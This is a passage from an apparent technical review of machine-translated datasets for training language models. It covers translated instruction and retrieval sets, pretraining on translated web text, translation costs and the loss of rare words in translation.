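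Wieting and Gimpel checked the quality of the dataset by scoring every pair for similarity, dividing the scores into five bands, and having two experts rate 100 pairs from each band. The experts found 86 strong paraphrases in the top band but only two in the bottom band, where the corpus had often matched a Czech sentence with the wrong English one. Wieting and Gimpel estimate that the dataset contains about 30 million strong paraphrases, though weighting the ratings by the size of each band gives about 26 million. Nearly all the translations were fluent, even in the bottom band, so a filter for fluency would have missed most of the bad pairs.

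mMARCO is a translated dataset for training search engines. Bonifacio and colleagues took 8.8 million English web passages and about 530,000 questions that people had typed into Bing, and translated them into 13 languages. Human judges had marked at least one relevant passage for each question. These labels apply to whole passages, so nobody has to find an answer span again.

The translation system handles questions and passages separately, so their words can still stop matching. It might translate "car" as *carro* in a Portuguese passage and *automóvel* in the question. This matters most for BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Its top thousand results included the relevant passage for 86% of questions in English but only 67% in German. A neural search model that compares meanings found the relevant passage for 87% of questions in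 German.

Bonifacio and colleagues made one version of mMARCO with open models from the University of Helsinki and another with Google Translate. They scored search results by mean reciprocal rank, which gives each question 1/*r* if the first relevant passage is in position *r*, gives 0 if none is in the top ten, and averages the results:

MRR = (1/N) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

Over ten languages, the smaller neural ranking model averaged 0.211 with the Helsinki translations and 0.274 with Google's. For Hindi, it scored 0.035 and 0.262. BM25, which needs no training, also scored much lower on the Helsinki Hindi translations (0.016 compared with 0.134), so the translated test set must have been badly damaged too. These scores therefore don't measure how much harm the training data did.

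The better evidence comes from Mr. TyDi, a search test with native questions and passages. A larger ranking model trained only on the English data averaged 0.532. Training on a mix of English and eight translated languages raised the average to 0.551. Scores rose in Bengali, Finnish and Swahili, which were not in the mix, but fell slightly in Arabic and Telugu. Translated data helped on native text, but most of the model's performance had already transferred from English.

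### Instruction datasets

Instruction datasets pair requests with good answers. Many translated sets come from two English ones, Alpaca and Dolly. Alpaca has 52,000 machine-generated instructions, and Dolly has 15,000 written by Databricks employees. The table compares three large translated collections, described in *Bactrian-X* (Li, Koto and colleagues, 2023), *Okapi* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) and *Aya Dataset* (2024).

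| Dataset | Translator | What it translated | Size | Quality control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bactrian-X | Google Translate | Instructions and inputs | 3.4 million pairs, 52 languages including English | Translation back into English; native speakers' ratings of answers in six languages |
| Okapi | ChatGPT | Instructions, inputs and answers | 158,000 examples in each of 26 languages | Detailed rules in the translation prompt |
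| Aya, translated part | NLLB, 3.3 billion parameters | Requests and answers from 19 datasets | 101 languages | Inspection of samples; volunteers' votes |

Bactrian-X and Okapi differ in whether their answers were translated. For Bactrian-X, Li and colleagues translated only the instructions and had ChatGPT answer them in each language, because they thought translated answers could introduce translationese and a foreign style. They also wanted to keep costs down, since generating the answers cost about $3,000, whereas translating the instructions alone cost about $10,000, and answers are several times longer. For Okapi, Lai and colleagues translated the answers as well, because they expected ChatGPT to make more mistakes when answering in other languages than in English.

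Neither group compared the two methods. Native speakers rated over 80% of Bactrian-X's answers as satisfactory in Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian, but gave many low ratings in Tamil and Burmese. So in 2023, Lai and colleagues' worry was justified for some low-resource languages. But a model trained on translated answers learns to write like the translation system, as in forward translation. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) used Li and colleagues' method for Japanese, with DeepL translating the instructions and two newer language models answering them.

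Okapi also used translation to make preference labels, which rank several answers to the same request. ChatGPT translated the answers into English, then ranked them for correctness, coherence and naturalness. But a clumsy Nepali answer can become smooth English, so the naturalness label partly reflects the quality of ChatGPT's translation.

The quality checks also had gaps. Li and colleagues translated 100 instructions per language back into English and compared them with the originals. The average score was 48 BLEU, and the lowest was 28, for Mongolian. This method catches lost content but can miss a gender added in translation, because the masculine *El doctor* translates back into "The doctor". After inspection, the Aya team dropped Arabic in Latin script and Minangkabau in Arabic script. Volunteers approved about 81% of the examples that people had written from scratch for the project,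 and approval was above 50% for every translated dataset.

*Aya Dataset* gives an example of a translation error from its translated test, which professionals corrected in six languages. One question from Dolly is which of "Bleak or Weary" is a species of fish. Bleak is a fish, but NLLB translated the options into Spanish as *Desanimado o cansado* ("discouraged or tired"), so the Spanish question has no correct answer.

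Other instructions break in translation because they are about language itself. In the translated data for *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, "Translate this sentence to English" became an instruction to translate it into Basque. A request to correct a grammar mistake is useless if the translation system corrects the mistake first. Tools such as Google Translate may also turn a function name like *print_sum* into an ordinary phrase, according to *Lost in Transcription* (2026), which translated programming questions into four Indian languages.

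### Selective translation

Selective translation keeps the parts of an example that translation would spoil, such as code, in their original form. Bactrian-X did this crudely, using a keyword search to find programming instructions and leaving them in English. Okapi prompted ChatGPT to preserve code and translate only the comments in it. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) uses a language model to assess each example separately. The model identifies the task, judges whether translation would spoil it, and marks the fields that must stay the same. It then translates or rewrites the example and checks that the result still makes sense.

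Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, tested selective translation for Hindi at NVIDIA. They translated 200,000 English training examples with Llama-3.1-405B, a large general-purpose model. They prompted it not to translate code, web addresses, file paths, formulas, formatting tags or examples that translation would spoil. For comparison, they also translated the data with Google's commercial system. Because Llama might have refused to translate harmful requests, they used Google's system for the unsafe 5% of the data in both versions.

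Paul and colleagues had a second language model rate each translation from 1 to 5 on fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format, and kept only those with full marks. They also checked that the translated answers still fitted their questions. This left about 100,000 of Llama's examples and 90,000 of Google's. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Hindi–English model on the 200,000 English examples plus varying amounts of Hindi.

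| Hindi data added | Open questions (1–5) | School maths (%) | Following instructions (%) | Conversation (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.71 | 30.1 | 44.2 | 3.44 |
| 100,000 filtered, Llama | 4.15 | 40.9 | 46.4 | 4.62 |
| 100,000 filtered, Google | 3.98 | 40.7 | 44.7 | 4.17 |
| 200,000 unfiltered, Llama | 4.18 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 4.43 |
| 200,000 unfiltered, Google | 4.05 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 4.55 |

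With filtered data, Llama's translations gave better results than Google's on all four tests at every size from 20,000 to 100,000 examples. Paul and colleagues conclude that selective translation is consistently better, but with all 200,000 unfiltered examples, Google's translations gave better results on three of the four tests. After further training on preference data, the two models scored about the same on maths, and the one trained on Google's translations scored slightly higher on following instructions. The conversation test had only 40 prompts, so differences in its scores are unreliable.

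The experiment also can't isolate the effect of leaving code and formulas alone. Llama translated whole requests and answers at once, while Paul and colleagues describe Google's system as working line by line, so Llama also had more context. A fairer test would give Llama the same texts with and without the instructions about what to leave alone. The benefit of translated Hindi is much clearer. Adding 20,000 of Llama's examples to the English data raised the maths score from 30.1% to 38.7%. Keeping the English data mattered too, because the score with those Hindi examples alone was only 29.5%.

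### Translated and native instructions

*The Art of Asking* (2025) cites a 2024 study, covered in a later section, in which native instruction data could outperform translated data, especially on tests written in the target language. Native data is scarce, so *The Art of Asking* rewrote translated requests instead and got much better results than with plain translations. *MIDB* (2025) ran translated versions of Alpaca through a model that repairs them. Language models trained on the repaired data did best overall in a comparison that included models trained on the unrepaired translations. Both results suggest that some of the disadvantage of translated data comes from faults that developers can fix without collecting native text.

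The language of the data matters more in instruction tuning than it did in Artetxe and colleagues' classification experiments, because the model has to write the language as well as read it. *Multi-SFT* (2026) compared multilingual instruction data with the same source datasets kept in English. The multilingual version gave better results on multilingual tests for seven of nine models. On English tests, the English version gave better results for seven of nine, mostly by small margins.

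For languages with very little native data, developers often combine translated and native data. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) compared several translation systems, then used Google Translate to translate Alpaca, Dolly and other English datasets into Wolof, a West African language. Two native speakers rated 50 of Google Translate's sentences. The developers considered the translations imperfect but usable, and trained on them together with native and bilingual Wolof text.

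## Can a language model be pretrained on translated text?

Instruction data mostly shapes how a model answers, while pretraining teaches it most of its vocabulary, grammar and general knowledge. A model pretrained on translated text therefore learns the language from a translation system's output. This is forward translation at its largest scale, with no native text on the output side to protect the model from the system's errors.

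Models pretrained on text translated from English have matched or beaten models pretrained on native text on many standard tests. They do worse on idioms, local knowledge and some tests of the language itself, but adding a modest amount of native text makes up much of the difference. It is less clear how much translation contributed to the good results, because the English source text was usually better filtered than the native text used for comparison.

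Until recently, experiments in pretraining on translated text used small models. Wang and colleagues list earlier models with 1 to 125 million parameters, including one for Indian languages that was trained on filtered translations. Their own model has 1.3 billion parameters.

### Scores on standard tests

Wang and colleagues built their corpus, TransWebEdu, by translating about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, one sentence at a time, into Arabic, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Welsh. With the English originals, the corpus has 1.7 trillion tokens. That total depends partly on how their software splits text into tokens. It splits Welsh and Arabic words into smaller pieces than English words, so the same documents take 115 billion tokens in English, 201 billion in Welsh and 311 billion in Arabic.

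They trained their model, TransWebLLM, from scratch on 1.5 trillion of these tokens, a little less than one pass through the corpus. They tested it on ten benchmarks covering school science, everyday reasoning, inference and paraphrase. Between three and nine of these were available in each language. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Swahili | Welsh | French | Nine non-English languages |
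|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransWebLLM | 1.3 billion | 1.5 trillion | 43.8 | 38.5 | 46.6 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.3 billion | 9 trillion | 37.8 | 31.6 | 44.9 | 40.6 |
| Gemma | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | 40.2 | 32.0 | 49.6 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 38.6 | 32.3 | 53.1 | 45.5 |

In Swahili and Welsh, TransWebLLM beat every model in the comparison, including a 3-billion-parameter model built for British languages, which scored 37.3% in Welsh. The general-purpose models scored 31 to 32% in Welsh, roughly what guessing would score on that mix of tests, so translated text gave TransWebLLM some ability in a language where they had almost none. In French, where native text is plentiful, Gemma and Qwen3 clearly beat TransWebLLM. But CroissantLLM, a French–English model trained on about 1.5 trillion tokens of French, scored 45.2%, slightly below TransWebLLM, which was trained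 on 150 billion tokens of translated French.

These models differ in design and in everything they were trained on, so the table can't isolate the effect of translation. The choice of tests also matters, because training on FineWeb-Edu's educational pages may help on ARC, a benchmark of grade-school science questions. The French results in Wang and colleagues' preprint are consistent with this. TransWebLLM scored 35.2% on ARC, compared with 25.8% for CroissantLLM, but it scored lower on XWinograd, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to (57.8%, compared with 66.3%).

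Translating each sentence separately damages the links between pronouns and the nouns they refer to, as when *El doctor* is followed by *Ella*, so the pipeline may have caused the low pronoun score. The evidence is thin, though, because the percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 questions, which would make the gap seven questions.

TransWebLLM also did poorly on Global-MMLU, a harder exam-style test with four options per question. It scored 25.7%, about the same as guessing. Several other small models, including the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, did no better, but Qwen3 scored 51.6%.

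Idahl and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training all the models themselves. Every model had the same design, with 2.15 billion parameters, and trained on 100 billion tokens. Some trained on MultiSynt/MT, which the team translated from English (FineTranslations was translated into English). Others trained on native web text from HPLT 2.0, the previous version of the HPLT 3.0 collection.

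The benchmark scores are averages over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. The models trained on OPUS-MT translations reached the native-data models' final score after about 28 billion tokens, 72% fewer than the native-data models needed. By 100 billion tokens they scored about 15% higher than the native-data models, equivalent to scoring 46 instead of 40 on a 100-point test.

The 72% may be an underestimate. Idahl and colleagues lowered the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model's weights, over the last fifth of training, which usually raises scores. The native-data models had benefited from this by the end of their training, but the translated-data models had not yet benefited at 28 billion tokens.

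However, Idahl and colleagues trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the scores would vary between runs, and they tested only one model size. All five languages have plenty of native text, while the corpus adds the most to languages that don't. It has 182 times as many tokens of Maltese as HPLT 3.0 and 153 times as many of Irish, but only about a sixth as many of Spanish. They didn't check whether training on the translated Maltese or Irish produces a good model.

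### Better text or successful translation?

The two corpora in this comparison differ in more than translation. The English source was the highest-scoring part of Nemotron-CC, a web collection that several automatic classifiers had rated for quality. HPLT 2.0 went through a different filtering process, and no equally strict selection. The result therefore combines two effects:

measured gain = gain from better source text + effect of translating it

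Idahl and colleagues measured only the combined effect of better source text and translation. If the gain were 6 points, translation might have added 1 point to a 5-point gain from better text, or reduced a 10-point gain by 4. They stress that the whole gain could come from the source text. To separate the effects, someone would have to filter native text just as strictly and train a model on it. TransWebLLM's results have the same weakness, since FineWeb-Edu is also strictly filtered.

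For a developer who wants a better Danish model, the distinction may not matter much, because few languages have enough text to filter as strictly as FineWeb-Edu does. FineWeb-Edu kept 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's roughly 15 trillion tokens, less than a tenth. The same rate would leave about 5 billion of the 63 billion Danish tokens in HPLT 3.0, and less than 100 million of the 1 billion Maltese tokens. The realistic alternatives to good translated text are ordinary native text or very little good native text.

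This confound makes it hard to tell how much translation harms a model, because the benefit of a better source could hide considerable damage. The headline result shows only that the damage was smaller than that benefit on these tests.

The better source may also have matched the tests more closely in subject. To check this, Idahl and colleagues converted documents and test questions into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. For each question, they found the 20 nearest documents in the two corpora combined. If both corpora covered the subject equally well, about half would be translated. The translated share was 82% for the harder part of ARC and 53% for HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a described scene continues.

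The translated corpus has more text close to what the benchmarks ask about. Idahl and colleagues describe this difference but don't treat it as proof of what caused the higher scores. If it did cause them, some of the gain would disappear on tests about other subjects.

They also checked whether the English pages contained the test questions. A search for matching word sequences flagged about 35,000 of the 155 million source documents. They trained a smaller model on the English text with and without those documents and found no consistent difference in scores. This makes copied questions an unlikely explanation, but a search for exact wording can't rule out a broader overlap in subject between the pages and the tests.

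### Does a better translator make a better model?

In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues used Mistral-7B to translate 64 billion tokens of English into French, German and Spanish, and pretrained a model on the result. They pretrained another on NLLB's sentence-by-sentence translations of the same text. After 470 billion tokens of training, the model trained on NLLB's translations averaged 46.57% across the four languages, and the one trained on Mistral's averaged 46.47%. The preprint reported 47.16% and 46.65%, also slightly in NLLB's favour.

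Idahl and colleagues found the same thing in Swedish, the one language in which they trained a model on every version of the corpus. The models trained on translations from OPUS-MT and both sizes of Tower+ scored almost identically throughout training. This is odd, because the native speakers who rated the translations had clearly preferred Tower+.

The likely explanation is that most of the benchmarks ask a model to choose an answer and don't score its writing, so a model that writes clumsily can still do well. Idahl and colleagues therefore also tested the models' writing. They collected 100 sentence openings in each of five languages (German, Spanish, Finnish, Italian and Swedish) and had each model continue them. DeepSeek V3.1, a large general-purpose language model, then compared each continuation with one from a model trained on native HPLT 2.0 text and picked the more fluent one.

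The translation system did make a difference here, with models trained on Tower+ translations winning more often than those trained on OPUS-MT translations. This matched the human ranking of the translations. The downstream models had learned some of the translation system's clumsiness, which the standard benchmarks had not detected. DeepSeek still judged every model trained on translated data to be at least as good as the model trained on native data.

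In a separate blind comparison, human raters mostly disagreed. They saw two continuations side by side and chose the more fluent one or declared a tie. Models trained on native data won more often in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, while models trained on translated data won more often only in Bokmål, the more widely used of the two written standards of Norwegian. Idahl and colleagues call the pattern preliminary because there were only 482 judgments, including 243 for Swedish and 20 for Spanish.

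Idahl and colleagues averaged DeepSeek's verdicts over its five languages, so readers can't compare them with the human verdicts for each language. If the disagreement is real, DeepSeek may partly have favored orderly, well-informed prose, which a better-filtered source would supply, over prose that sounds native. Native speakers are better judges of what sounds native, but settling the question will take many more judgments.

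### Tests written in the language

Tests that native speakers write from scratch expose larger weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested TransWebLLM on two sets of French questions, one on grammar and one on vocabulary. It averaged 65.1%, compared with 79.0% for CroissantLLM and 77.3% and 72.3% for the multilingual models BLOOM and mGPT. TransWebLLM had scored highest of the four on the standard French benchmarks, 3 points above BLOOM and almost 7 above mGPT, so anyone choosing among them by those scores would have picked the model that did worst on grammar and vocabulary.

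The Indonesian test was COPAL-ID, which covers cause and effect in local situations and was written by native speakers in both standard and Jakartan Indonesian. Each question offers two answers, so guessing would score 50%. TransWebLLM scored 48.8%. It had beaten the similar-sized Qwen2.5 on the standard Indonesian benchmarks, so the low score wasn't simply due to an inability to read Indonesian. TransWebLLM had learned the language from translations of American and other English-language web pages, which seldom describe life in Jakarta.

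Wang and colleagues looked for signs that TransWebLLM processes other languages through English by converting the output of each layer into words and checking which language they belonged to. When the models read other languages, TransWebLLM's middle layers produced less English than those of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, possibly because English made up only a small part of its training text. TransWebLLM's gaps in local knowledge come from what the training text is about, so an equal balance of languages does not fill them.

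Idahl and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison, in Norwegian. They trained two models on native text, from HPLT 2.0 and HPLT 3.0, and two on translations, from OPUS-MT and the smaller Tower+ model. They used NorEval, a collection of 24 human-created datasets covering both written standards of Norwegian, Bokmål and Nynorsk, to test all four models at 11 points during training.

Throughout training, the native-data models scored higher in both written standards on completing Norwegian idioms and on quiz questions from NRK, the public broadcaster. They also had higher final averages over the whole collection. Later in training, the translated-data models did better on two tests of common sense and elementary science that people had adapted from English.

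In the Norwegian comparison, as in the headline one, the English source text had a quality advantage, but the models trained on translations still did worse overall. So well-filtered English, once translated, is a poor substitute for ordinary Norwegian when a model needs to learn idioms and local knowledge. The models probably do badly on the quiz and the idioms for different reasons. English web pages contain few of the facts needed for a Norwegian quiz, and even a perfect translation wouldn't add them. A translator can write a Norwegian idiom, but has little reason to when the English sentence uses plain words.

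### Larger models and simpler English

A larger model might use its extra capacity to memorise the quirks of translated text, in which case its predictions of native text would stop improving or get worse. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, tested this by using OPUS-MT to translate English web pages, books, social media posts and encyclopedia articles into Indonesian and Tamil, then training models of 124, 355 and 774 million parameters.

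Larger models generally had lower loss, meaning better predictions, on 200 million tokens of native text they had never seen, even though they were trained only on translations. The improvement slowed at the largest size. The models were therefore learning something about Indonesian and Tamil beyond the patterns specific to the translator's output.

Grammar scores didn't follow the same pattern. Velasco and Roque tested the models on pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature, checking whether each model gave the correct sentence a higher probability. In Tamil, accuracy fell from 66.2% for the smallest translated-data model to 62.8% for the largest. In Indonesian, it stayed between 47.6% and 50.5%, about the same as guessing. The native-data models' scores also fluctuated as size increased, so the test may be too noisy to detect a trend.

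All these models are small. Both Wang et al. and Idahl et al. say they don't know whether their results would hold for much larger ones.

Velasco and Roque also had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the English with shorter sentences and more common words to make it easier to translate accurately. This reduced the number of distinct words from 12.7 million to 9.6 million. The models trained on translations of the simplified text had a higher loss on native text at every size, in both languages, because the rewriting had removed variety that the models needed. In one case, it turned "his bark is worse than his bite" into a plain statement that the person is grumpy but won't hurt anyone.

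Some of the harm may have come from mistakes in the rewriting. For example, Llama replaced a passage about keyboard shortcuts with a note about output format. On other measures, simplification did little or no harm. Neither group of models was consistently better at sentiment analysis or inference, and after later training on native text, the models that had started from simplified English scored higher on grammar in three of six comparisons. Still, simplification takes extra computing and brings no reliable benefit, so Velasco and Roque recommend translating the original text.

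### Adding native text

TransWebLLM's French and Indonesian improved quickly once it trained on text people wrote in those languages. Wang and colleagues trained it on another 90 billion tokens, about 40 billion from ordinary web pages in all ten languages and the rest from more of the translated corpus. The web text made up less than 3% of the model's total training, but the French grammar and vocabulary average rose from 65.1% to 74.8%. Indonesian accuracy on COPAL-ID rose from 48.8% to 57.6%, though two models built for Southeast Asian languages still scored higher, at about 62%.

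The average on the standard non-English benchmarks rose by only 1.1 points. Native text helped most where the translated text had been weakest.

But the new text differed in subject as well as origin. Wang and colleagues added it because TransWebEdu is heavily educational, and general web pages also cover shopping, gossip and local news. Translated pages on the same subjects might have produced some of the same improvement. They also didn't train a model for the same extra time on translated text alone, although more of the same corpus seems unlikely to have raised the French score by ten points.

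Training on a further 62 billion tokens, including multiple-choice questions, code, and questions with answers, raised the model's French average to 76.1% and its COPAL-ID score to 59.0%. Most of the specialised material was in English. The Global-MMLU score rose to 32.3%, so at least some of the model's earlier poor result on that exam came from gaps in its training text.

Velasco and Roque found that pretraining on translated text can make a limited amount of native text more useful. They continued training their translated-data models on 1 billion tokens of native Indonesian or 2.5 billion of native Tamil. These models predicted native text better than models trained only on the same amount of native text. In Tamil, they also beat models trained on twice as much native text (5 billion tokens).

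The table shows accuracy in percent for the 774-million-parameter models trained on translations of the original English. The native-only models were trained on the full 4.3 billion tokens of Indonesian or 5 billion of Tamil.

| Test | Translated only | Translated, then native | Native only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian grammar | 49.7 | 54.5 | 57.4 |
| Tamil grammar | 62.8 | 72.8 | 70.9 |
| Indonesian sentiment | 62.6 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
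| Tamil sentiment | 90.6 | 92.1 | 86.2 |
| Indonesian inference | 61.6 | 61.4 | 56.6 |
| Tamil inference | 43.6 | 45.6 | 43.4 |
| Indonesian toxicity | 45.2 | 48.3 | 54.7 |

In Tamil, the combination beat native text alone on every test. It used 7.3 billion training tokens in total against 5 billion, but a developer who has run out of native Tamil can't match that without translating or repeating text. The result is more surprising because the Tamil translations were probably poor. OPUS-MT scored only 4.6 BLEU for Tamil, compared with 38.7 for Indonesian, although BLEU scores aren't comparable across languages and tend to be low for languages with long, complex words like Tamil.

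The sentiment and inference scores need some caution because the fine-tuning may have favoured models pretrained on translated text. Before those tests, Velasco and Roque fine-tuned every model on machine translations of labelled English examples.

Toxicity detection showed the opposite result despite the same kind of fine-tuning. A model with no pretraining scored 41.0%. Pretraining on translations added about 4 points, and pretraining on native text added almost 14. Velasco and Roque attribute the difference to culture, since what counts as an insult varies from one society to another. Register may also matter, because half of their English source was FineWeb-Edu and another tenth was Wikipedia, which are poor sources of abusive language.

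Idahl and colleagues also recommend using translations to complement native data. The best proportions remain unknown. Wang and colleagues lacked the computing power to compare different mixtures, and Velasco and Roque tested only one amount of native text per language.

### What the translation costs

Translating a pretraining corpus with a small dedicated model can take less compute than training on it. Wang and colleagues report that NLLB needed at most 168 GPU-hours per language, or about 1,500 for all nine languages, while training TransWebLLM took 8,366. They describe the translation as running on a single GPU in their preprint but on four in the published version. If each language instead took up to 168 hours on all four GPUs, the total would be about 6,000 GPU-hours, still less than the training.

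Translating with a general language model takes far more computing. Wang and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B's translations into three languages took about 6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which comes to about 1.2 × 10²² for TransWebLLM. By that estimate, translating into three languages with Mistral took five times as much computing as training TransWebLLM on ten languages, and it did not improve the benchmark scores.

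For MultiSynt/MT, Idahl and colleagues estimate that the two Tower+ models used 1.38 million kilowatt-hours of energy, or about 66,000 for each language and model size, with total emissions of about 494 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Their OPUS-MT runs used about 12 kilowatt-hours per hundredth of the corpus with the smaller models and about 25 with the larger ones, or 1,200 to 2,500 per language. Tower+ therefore used roughly 25 to 55 times as much energy for the same source text. DeepSeek rated the models trained on Tower+ translations as somewhat more fluent, but they scored no higher on the standard benchmarks.

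## Why does translated output exaggerate the patterns in its training data?

Translation systems tend to use common forms more often than those forms appear in the training data, and rare forms less often. Much of this exaggeration comes from decoding. Systems built on language models lose less variety, but most still translate more literally than people do, partly because of the examples developers train them on.

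### One step of amplification

Spanish has two everyday verbs for "start", *empezar* and *comenzar*, and nothing in "The meeting starts at nine" favours either. Suppose a translation system's training data uses *empezar* in 70% of such sentences and *comenzar* in 30%, and the system has learned these proportions exactly.

If the system translates 1,000 such sentences and always picks the most probable output, it writes *empezar* 1,000 times, even though its probabilities are correct. If it samples instead, it writes *empezar* about 700 times.

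A developer then mixes the 1,000 most-probable translations with 1,000 native sentences, of which 700 use *empezar*. The mixture has 1,700 uses of *empezar* in 2,000 sentences, so the downstream model sees it 85% of the time. In general, if the common form has a share *p* above one half, and translations make up a share *s* of the mixture:

share of the common form = (1 − s)p + s

The rarer form's share becomes (1 − s)(1 − p). When half the text is translated, *comenzar* falls from 30% to 15%. With no native text, it disappears. Sampling translations doesn't change the proportions, because (1 − s)p + sp = *p*.

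This is the worst case, since context often settles the choice. "Picture" in "She took a picture with her phone" means a photograph, so a good system gives *foto* nearly all the probability, and picking the most probable word is correct. Suppose context settles 80% of the cases, the common form is right in 70% of those, and the system gets them all right. The exaggeration comes only from the other 20%, where the system always picks the common form. The common form then makes up 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 76% of the cases in the translations, and 73% in an equal mixture with native text.

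### Evidence from decoding

*To Diverge or Not to Diverge* measured the effect on sentence structure, using a million English sentences for each of three target languages. It counted how often a word kept the same grammatical role and surroundings in translation. For French, the rate was 37.9% in human translations and 44.7% with beam search. For German, the rates were 45.8% and 51.8%, and for Chinese, 21.2% and 22.6%. When the same models generated translations by sampling instead of beam search, they kept the English structure less often than the human translators did, so the models had learned the variety in their training data and beam search removed it.

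The excess was largest where the English-like structure had a share of about 40 to 50%. The simple formula would give a sudden jump at one half, but real probabilities differ from sentence to sentence, which would smooth the jump into a hump. The formula can't explain why beam search also favoured English-like structures that human translators seldom used. The study's tentative explanation is that something in the design of translation models favours these structures.

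Sampling restores variety but makes translation quality much worse. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) compared human and machine translations from English in 54 language pairs. They scored literalness from 0 to 1 with an index that combines measures such as how closely the words and sentence structures match. The larger of their two NLLB models scored 0.615 with beam search and 0.583 with sampling, close to the human translations at 0.582. But with sampling, its average error score, on a scale from 0 to 25, rose from 6.9 to 13.3. They left the worst translations out of the literalness comparison, so the near-human score covers only the better sampled translations.

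### An early measurement outside translation

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured bias amplification in models that label photographs. For each activity, the paper calculated the share of images in which the person doing it was a woman, first in the training labels and then in the model's predictions for new images. Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training labels and 84% in the predictions.

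On average across all the activities, the predictions favoured the more common gender by 5.0 percentage points more than the training labels did. For a second model, which labelled objects, the average was 3.6 points. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, but those with the most lopsided training labels tended to show more of it.

Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the predictions to bring the gender ratios close to those in the training data. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects. Accuracy barely fell, so the exaggeration had added very little to it.

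### Lost words and word forms

The simplest measure of variety in vocabulary is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "A large house, a big garden and a huge pool" has ten words, eight of them different, so its ratio is 0.8. If a translator uses "big" all three times, only six different words remain and the ratio falls to 0.6. Words repeat more as a text gets longer, so the ratio is only useful for comparing texts of similar length.

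Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019), in *Lost in Translation*, applied this and two other measures to proceedings of the European Parliament. They trained three types of system to translate from English into French and Spanish, with about 1.47 million sentence pairs for each language: phrase-based systems, recurrent neural networks, and Transformers, the design behind most current translation and language models. Each system then translated the English sentences from its own training set. Because it had already trained on human translations of those sentences, unfamiliar text could not explain a loss of variety.

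The original French had 2.93 different words per 1,000, while the Transformer's French had 1.09. The Transformer never used about 87,600 of the roughly 131,000 different words in the original, and all but three of those unused words had been less frequent than average. In an informal look at 15 English words, "picture" was translated in the original Spanish as *imagen*, *imágenes*, *visión*, *foto* and several other words. All the systems used *imagen*, already the most common translation, even more often, and never used the rarest ones.

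These figures overstate the loss in an ordinary system, because the neural models could not build rare words from word pieces. In *Machine Translationese*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021) ran a similar experiment with models that could. The Transformer's type-token ratio for French was 31% below the original's, compared with 63% below in the 2019 experiment.

The table shows some of the 2021 results for French. The form-variety score is an average over words with at least two forms, and it is higher when a word's uses are spread more evenly across its forms.

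| French text | Different words per 1,000 | Share of text outside the 2,000 commonest words (%) | Form variety | Uses of *présidente* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.02 | 13.6 | 75.2 | 1,490 |
| Phrase-based | 1.79 | 11.7 | 69.0 | 496 |
| Recurrent network | 1.56 | 10.9 | 69.3 | 291 |
| Transformer | 2.07 | 11.8 | 73.1 | 617 |

The translations were less varied than the original text on all nine of the study's measures. This comparison is with the systems' own training data, so the systems amplified patterns in the strict sense. The Transformer generally kept more variety than the other systems and also translated best, so better translation doesn't have to mean a narrower vocabulary.

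The last column of the table shows that the feminine singular made up 1.5% of the uses of "president" in the original French, but only 0.6% in the Transformer's French. Losing a synonym may do little harm, and consistent wording can even help in technical writing. Losing a word form is more serious because the remaining forms may be grammatically wrong. A later section covers gender in detail.

The 2019 experiment also shows how back-translation limits the loss of vocabulary. A Transformer translated the Spanish half of the training data into English, and the number of different English words dropped from 113,692 to 40,629. A new model then trained with this English as input and the original Spanish as output. The smaller English vocabulary did not make its Spanish less varied. On sentences outside the training data, the model used 3.15 different Spanish words per 1,000, compared with 3.04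 for a model trained on the original pairs.

### Do language-model translators still lose variety?

*Losing our Tail, Again* (2025), a position paper, argues that language models tend to overuse common forms and drop rare ones because they learn to predict the next word. Next-word prediction need not have this effect, since a model that learns the correct proportions of each form and samples from them will preserve them. Recent measurements suggest that models still lose rare forms, but less than before.

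*A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) compared translations of 600 film and television subtitles. The type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) was 33.0% for OPUS-MT, 34.8% for GPT-5 and 35.0% for a human translator. Annotators had picked lines where OPUS-MT's translation sounded unnatural, so the comparison probably makes that model look worse than usual.

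GPT-5's vocabulary was almost as varied as the human's, but its translations were not always as idiomatic. One subtitle about a house reads, "It's got good bones." OPUS-MT translated "bones" literally, and GPT-5 wrote that the house had "good basic prerequisites". The human alternative, *Den har bra stomme*, refers to the building's frame and keeps the image. A type-token ratio can't detect this difference. The annotators judged GPT-5's version as good as the human one in about 40% of cases and better in 6%.

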